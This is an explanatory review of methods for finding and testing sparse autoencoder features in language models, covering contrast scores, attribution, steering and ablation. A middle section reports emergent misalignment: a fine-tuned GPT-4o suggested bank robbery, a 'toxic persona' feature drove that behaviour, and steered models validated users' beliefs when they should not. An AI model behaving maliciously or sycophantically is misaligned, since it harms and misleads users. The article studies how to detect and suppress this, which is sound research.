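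They compared ordinary, token-level SAEs with *chunk-level* ones, which encode the average activity over a stretch of 32 to 512 tokens. On passages that backtrack without cues, the feature from one chunk-level SAE detected 66%, while those from two token-level SAEs detected fewer than 5%. Backtracking takes several sentences and no single token has to mark it, so the failures that critics attribute to contrasts may come partly from using SAEs that encode one token at a time.

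The test was harder for the token-level SAEs, though, because the cue-free passages left out the words on which their features had fired and the cue-only passages included them. Wang and colleagues defend this by arguing that real searches also need to find reasoning that lacks such words. The score averages the share of cue-free passages detected and the share of cue-only passages rejected. Three other chunk-level SAEs scored 59–64%, compared with 47% and 26% for the token-level ones. A feature that never fired would score 50%, so even the better results are modest.

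Another check is to test the features on held-out topics. For each layer of the Gemma 3 models, Ma and colleagues compared the top 100 features from the maths problems with those from the general questions. Only 11 to 32 features were on both lists, far more than the one or so expected by chance, so most of the features were specific to one kind of text. Searching on several topics and ranking each feature by its weakest result, as in the search for name-recognition features, would remove these topic-specific features.

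Before searching for SAE features, it's worth training a simple classifier on properties of the prompts that shouldn't matter, such as length, punctuation and closing phrases. If it can tell the positive prompts from the negative ones, an SAE feature can separate them using the same properties. Paraphrases help with cues nobody thought to list, but a person or a different model from the one that wrote them should check that they still contain the concept.

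## Do highly ranked features change what the model does?

A feature could pass every test for cues and still have no influence on the model's behaviour. It might track backtracking perfectly, for example, while later layers take the same information from somewhere else. Activations and contrasts are therefore evidence of what the model represents, but finding which features affect the output requires steering, ablation or attribution.

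Researchers had already encountered this distinction with *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's activity. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment that deleted the information a probe had found. The probe's accuracy in predicting a property did not reliably indicate how much the model depended on it.

### Rank first, then steer

Testing a feature by steering means generating and grading many answers, so nobody does it for millions of features. Researchers usually rank the features first with a method that needs little compute, then steer with the highest-ranked ones to test them.

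Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used such a search at OpenAI. Emergent misalignment occurs when developers fine-tune a model on bad answers in one narrow area and it becomes malicious on unrelated questions. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. The search went as follows:

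1. They ran 44 prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, and used an SAE with 2.1 million features to measure how much each feature's average activation rose. They averaged the rise over nine misaligned models.
2. They kept the 1,000 features with the largest rise and numbered them by rank.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these features at a fixed strength, and a language model graded the answers for misalignment.
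4. They adjusted the strength for the most effective features so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent, and kept the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly.

The strongest feature, number 10, fires on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Adding this "toxic persona" feature made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The next three features, numbers 89, 31 and 55, all concern sarcasm.

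The ranking placed the four strongest features in the top 100 of 2.1 million, but the order within the list did not reliably predict how strong a feature's effect would be. The nine features ranked above the toxic persona had weaker effects, and six of the final ten ranked below 200. One of them ranked 573rd, so other effective features may well fall below the cutoff of 1,000.

Ranking by the rise in activation also leaves out features that fine-tuning suppressed. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) repeated the search on the 1,000 features whose activation had fallen most. Adding back the feature that had fallen furthest, which seems to represent the model's usual assistant persona, brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model. But many of the best features for restoring good behaviour had little effect when OpenAI subtracted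 them from the original model, so a researcher who had only tried to cause misalignment would have dismissed them. Perhaps other features also support good behaviour, and removing one isn't enough.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was fairly easy. They already knew about the behaviour, a grader could detect it, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so misalignment was likely to be among the largest changes. Longer and more varied training would change many other features too.

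### Comparing two answers to the same prompt

Dupre la Tour and Mossing worried that the features whose activation changes most might not be the ones that cause the bad answers. The method also requires two closely related models, one with the behaviour and one without it. They replaced the first stage with attribution, using pairs of completions that one model wrote for the same prompt. One completion in each pair, *C*⁺, shows the behaviour, and the other, *C*⁻, doesn't. The attribution of feature *i* to a completion *C* is

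$$\delta_i(C) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{g}_t(C)\right)\left(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}_t-\bar{\mathbf{x}})\right)$$

where *T* is the number of tokens in the prompt, **x**ₜ is the model's activity at token *t*, **x̄** is its average activity over many prompts, and **g**ₜ(*C*) is the gradient of the completion's log-probability. The ranking uses the difference, averaged over all the pairs:

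$$\Delta_i = \delta_i(C^+) - \delta_i(C^-)$$

Both completions follow the same prompt, so they share the same **x**ₜ and only the gradients differ. Suppose the prompt has one token, and the activity there is 2 units above average along a feature's direction. If the gradient along that direction is 0.3 for the misaligned completion and −0.1 for the aligned one, the attributions are 0.6 and −0.2, and the difference is 0.8. A grammar feature that helps both completions equally scores zero, however active it is. The formula covers only the prompt's tokens, so it leaves out activity that begins during the answer.

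One study tested whether steering with highly ranked features changes the behavior of two models. The first had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become broadly misaligned, and the study collected 35 pairs of its completions. The second sometimes validated a user's beliefs when it shouldn't, and the study collected 148 pairs. For each model, the study took the 100 features with the largest attribution differences, subtracted each one from the misaligned model and added it to a separate, well-behaved one. For comparison, it did the same with the 100 features whose activations differed most between those two models.

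In both cases, the attribution list contained more features that could steer the model towards or away from the behaviour, and the average effect was larger. The researchers did not find this surprising, since attribution estimates an effect on the output and an activation difference does not. But the attribution list also came from comparing two completions from the same model, while the activation-difference list came from comparing two models. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the closer comparison and not from the gradients. Ranking features by their difference in activation between the paired completions would help to separate the two explanations.

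The same feature came first on both attribution lists. Steering with it also increased both behaviours more than steering with any other tested feature, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. GPT-5 labelled the feature as long political arguments based on the texts that activated it most, but described the steered answers as provocative, aggressive and incendiary. A search through labels based on activations would probably have missed this feature, because political argument has no obvious connection with agreeing too readily with a user.

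### What activates a feature and what it promotes

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured how often the text that activates a feature matches the text it promotes. They started with the *logit lens*, which treats a feature's decoder direction as the model's final vector and lists the tokens with the highest logits. They kept the top 20 tokens and calculated two scores for each feature.

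The *input score* is the share of the tokens with the feature's strongest activations that also appear on this list. To find the *output score*, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strongly amplified the feature. They then looked up the highest-ranked token from the list among the model's predictions for the next word:

$$S_{\mathrm{out}} = \left(1-\frac{r}{V}\right)p \;-\; \left(1-\frac{r_0}{V}\right)p_0$$

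Here *r* is the token's rank, *p* is its probability and *V* is the size of the vocabulary. The second term is the same quantity without steering, which is usually close to zero. If amplifying a feature gives one of its tokens the top rank and a probability of 0.81, the score is about 0.81.

They scored 100 randomly chosen features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, it was the other way round, and in between both were low. Features with high scores on both were rare. These two examples come from the smaller model:

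| Feature | Input score | Output score | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Primary" (layer 8) | 0.82 | 0.000005 | little effect at first, then "school" over and over |
| "Hair" (layer 22) | 0 | 0.81 | a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair |

Arad and colleagues then counted how many of a feature's listed tokens appeared in each steered text. The average for all features was 0.5–0.6. Removing features with output scores below 0.01, about 60% of the total, raised the average by around 0.4. Raising the threshold to 0.9 brought it to 1.1–1.4. Choosing later layers explains only part of the increase, because features from those layers averaged about 0.8 before any filtering. However, the output score and the count use the same list of tokens, so a feature that scores high on one is more likely to score high on the other.

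AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, is a more independent test. It combines grades for whether the text includes the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. These are the results for two layers of Gemma 2 9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| The same, with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
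| Asking for the concept in the prompt | **1.075** | **1.072** |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but they compare their filtered features with the original AxBench results. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the gain is 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The filtered averages also seem to leave out concepts whose features failed the filter, which may be the harder ones. The output score does help to choose features for steering, but the gain is smaller than the reported one, and asking the model in a prompt still works about twice as well.

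A feature with a low output score can still affect what the model does. The score depends on a single predicted token after a neutral prompt, while a feature like the toxic persona changes the character of a whole answer. Wang and colleagues found that feature in a middle layer. Arad and colleagues found low output scores in the middle layers of other models, so a strict filter on output score might have removed it.

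Similarly, a label that describes what activates a feature may not describe how the feature affects the model's output. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a feature's label and three sets of steered text, one of which came from steering with that feature. For residual-stream dictionaries of Gemma 2, the model picked the right set 49% of the time when the label came from the texts that most activated the feature, and 57% when it came from the logit lens. Guessing would give 33%. Labels based on both kinds of evidence did best. One feature fires on text about business competition and promotes words about war. Only the two together suggest its likely role, producing phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

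### How much the order of the list matters

Many researchers steer with groups of features at once. Liu and colleagues did this using each of the four contrast scores they compared to choose the features, on tasks that included changing the sentiment of a text and making it less toxic. On Llama 2 7B, steering with the features that had the largest differences in mean activation raised the success rate for reducing toxicity from 63% to 81%. Steering with the difference in raw activity, without an SAE, reached 68%. On Gemma 2 2B the two methods were closer, at 74% and 71%. The top of a contrast ranking therefore contains features that can change the output.

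The exact order seems to matter much less. When Liu and colleagues increased the number of features from 100 to 1,500, success rose at first but then levelled off or fell. In another experiment on Gemma 2 2B, they kept the top 50 features and chose the other 50 at random from ranks 51 to 150. They repeated this 32 times, and some of the random groups beat the original top 100. If all the features in that range were equally useful, about half of the random groups would win by chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the order is uninformative in the middle of the list than that the ranking fails at the top.

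Liu and colleagues suspect that the cause is *feature splitting*, in which an SAE divides one concept among several features with similar directions. Some of these may score highly on the chosen texts while others don't, even if they would steer equally well. The researchers therefore added the closest neighbours of the top features and weighted each by its cosine similarity, so a neighbour with a similarity of 0.7 received 70% of its usual strength. This raised the average success rate in all 24 combinations of model, score and task, by between 0.02 and 4.5 percentage points. The average gain was 1.4 points, so the original rankings had not missed much.

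Similar decoder directions also complicate steering with a single feature. If two directions have a cosine similarity of *c*, steering by α along one also moves the model's activations by α*c* along the other. *Look Before You Steer* measured how much steering each feature needed to raise a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. In Gemma 2 9B, features with closer neighbours tended to need less, with a rank correlation of −0.55. One possible reason is that steering also activates the neighbours, which then cause part of the effect.

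### Why observed activations can't settle the effect

The non-identification proof by Guo and colleagues explains why better statistics wouldn't fully solve the problem. Suppose that two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) always fire together, so that the activity is always (*a*, *a*), and that the output is always *a*. Later layers could be computing the output in any of these ways:

| Possible computation | Output on every observed text | Effect of adding 1 along the first direction |
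|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | *a* | +1 |
| *x*₂ | *a* | 0 |
| 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂ | *a* | +3 |
| 2*x*₂ − *x*₁ | *a* | −1 |

All four fit the data perfectly, so no correlation, contrast or regression can determine the size of the effect, or even its sign. The general proof likewise takes any function that fits the observations and adds a term that depends only on directions in which the observed activity doesn't vary. The new function fits equally well but predicts a different effect.

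Two features rarely activate in exactly the same pattern, but a model's activity has thousands of dimensions and a set of prompts covers only some of them. Guo and colleagues' largest group of matched prompts had eleven members, so the differences in activity between them could span at most ten directions. Nearly all of a typical steering step lay outside the directions its group covered. Adding prompts helps only if they vary the activity in the direction of the step.

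Researchers can still fit a regression and use its slope to predict the effect of an intervention. Guo and colleagues prove that the error of such a prediction splits exactly into three parts:

- The output may follow a curve. If it is 0 when a feature's activation is below 4 and 1 when it is above 6, then prompts with activations of 2 and 8 give a regression slope of 1/6. Yet a small change to either activation would do nothing.
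- Something else may vary along with the feature. In the table above, a regression on the first feature has a slope of 1 even if the model uses only the second. This part also covers tokens that the regression doesn't read.
- The size of the intervention may vary with the model's sensitivity to it. Suppose a feature has activations of 10 and 0 on two prompts, where the slopes are 0 and 1. Multiplying the averages predicts that switching the feature off will change the output by 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, but it changes neither output. Steering avoids this error, because it adds the same amount to every prompt.

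The first two parts made up 89–98% of the total when Guo and colleagues added up their sizes in the ablation tests.

For the features with the largest regression slopes, the slope was typically 130–400 times the real effect of a small steering step. The gradient's prediction was closer in all 380 cases. The regression's errors help explain why it so rarely predicted the direction of an ablation's effect correctly. In the "Turkish" example, the gradient predicted that switching off the top-ranked feature would barely change the answer's log-probability and that switching off the 23rd would raise it by 0.22 standard deviations. The actual increase from switching off the 23rd was 0.20.

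Guo and colleagues also checked which score could be used to pick the best feature for steering. In 28 combinations of model and task, they took the features that a statistical test had associated with the output and counted how often each score ranked the feature with the largest steering effect first. Random choice would succeed in about three of the 28 combinations.

| Size of steering step | Attribution | Association with the output | Regression slope |
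|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation of the feature's value | **28** | 4 | 2 |
| The feature's maximum activation | **16** | 3 | 1 |
| Twice the maximum | **10** | 4 | 3 |
| Five times the maximum | **5** | 2 | 3 |

The attributions and the steering effects came from the same prompts, which favours attribution. In all 28 combinations tested on new prompts, switching off groups of up to ten features selected by attribution changed the answer more than switching off groups selected by correlation. Attribution also beat a contrast between prompts with high and low answer probabilities in 24 of the combinations, but this advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Its advantage over the association score wasn't significant either. According to the proof, activation-based scores can fail completely, but some did reasonably well in practice.

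### Rankings as a first filter

Activation rankings are still useful, and Guo and colleagues themselves recommend them for finding candidates. A first filter doesn't have to put features in the right order, as long as it keeps the useful ones. Wang and colleagues' ranking kept at least ten useful features and made steering practical.

*Look Before You Steer* takes the 300 features with the highest contrast between safety-related prompts and neutral text, drops those whose direction barely shifts the model's predictions, and steers with the rest at increasing strengths. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, 75 features remained, and 73 of them raised the refusal rate by at least ten percentage points. At layer 36, only 54 of 100 did.

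On Llama 3.1, all 300 features passed the filter and all 300 raised refusals. This perfect result is suspicious. The study had no random directions for comparison, so perhaps almost any strong steering makes this model refuse more. Random directions can do considerable damage. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered with random directions of matching size, the text lost about a third of its word variety. Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared their results with the typical effects of random features, which makes those results easier to trust.

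A two-stage search also can't show whether its first stage rejected features that work. Steering with a random sample of the rejected features would give a rough estimate of how many do, with modest compute. If none of 1,000 sampled features worked, then probably fewer than about 0.3% of the rejected features work. In a dictionary of 2.1 million features, that could still be more than 6,000.

### Attribution is local

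Attribution is a better guide to effects than activation, but only for one output and for small changes. For a step of size *s*, the leading terms are

$$\text{effect} \approx (\text{slope})\,s + \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{curvature})\,s^2$$

and attribution keeps only the first. Doubling the step doubles the estimate but quadruples the main error, so the error doubles relative to the estimate. Zhang and Wang trace most of this curvature to the way later layers respond, which makes it hard to predict from the part of the model that a researcher changes.

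This fits the decline from 28 successes to 5 in the table above. When Guo and colleagues steered by a feature's maximum activation, the effect per unit differed from the attribution by more than half in 4–24% of the cases they had selected by association. At five times the maximum, the share rose to 65–74%. The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration used ten times the maximum, and attribution would probably be little help in predicting the result at that strength.

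Summing the attributions of several features can also wrongly predict the effect of changing them all at once, which matters for anyone who wants to steer with a whole list of features. For a prompt about the most widely spoken language in Italy, Guo and colleagues switched off two groups of ten features. According to the summed attributions, the probability of "Italian" should have risen both times, but it fell.

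It isn't settled whether a ranking for steering should include the activation. Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend ranking by the slope alone. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) compared the two options in an image model. Ranking by slope alone gave a larger response at low steering strengths, but the effect levelled off sooner. Multiplying the slope by the activation made steering more selective, especially when it combined many features.

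### Features that don't steer, and features that steer through a cue

A feature that fails a steering test may still represent the concept, because its effect might appear in a behaviour that the researchers didn't measure. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal actions but didn't make its answers less accurate, whereas one of the sarcasm features reduced accuracy. Testing only for accuracy would have missed the toxic persona feature's effect.

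Such a feature can also serve as a warning sign. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active with as little as 5% bad data. The misalignment score was still zero at 5% and rose only with larger shares. For monitoring, it may not matter whether the feature causes the behaviour, as long as its activation reliably rises before the behaviour appears.

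A feature can pass a steering test without making the model write about the concept in its label. Arad and colleagues describe a feature in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B that fires on the word "contact" and has fairly high input and output scores. Amplifying it made the model write "lenses" repeatedly, as if the preceding word were "contact". Similarly, a feature for "mission" produced "statement", and one for "primary" produced "school".

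Ma and colleagues suggest that a feature for "wait" might likewise make a model check its work more only because it makes the model write the word. This could be tested by steering with the feature while preventing the model from writing "wait" or its synonyms. If the extra checking disappears, the feature probably works through the word. If it continues, the feature affects reasoning in some other way. The test would be worth repeating with several phrasings of each prompt, since *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier studies in which the effect of steering varied between prompts and was sometimes the opposite of what was intended.
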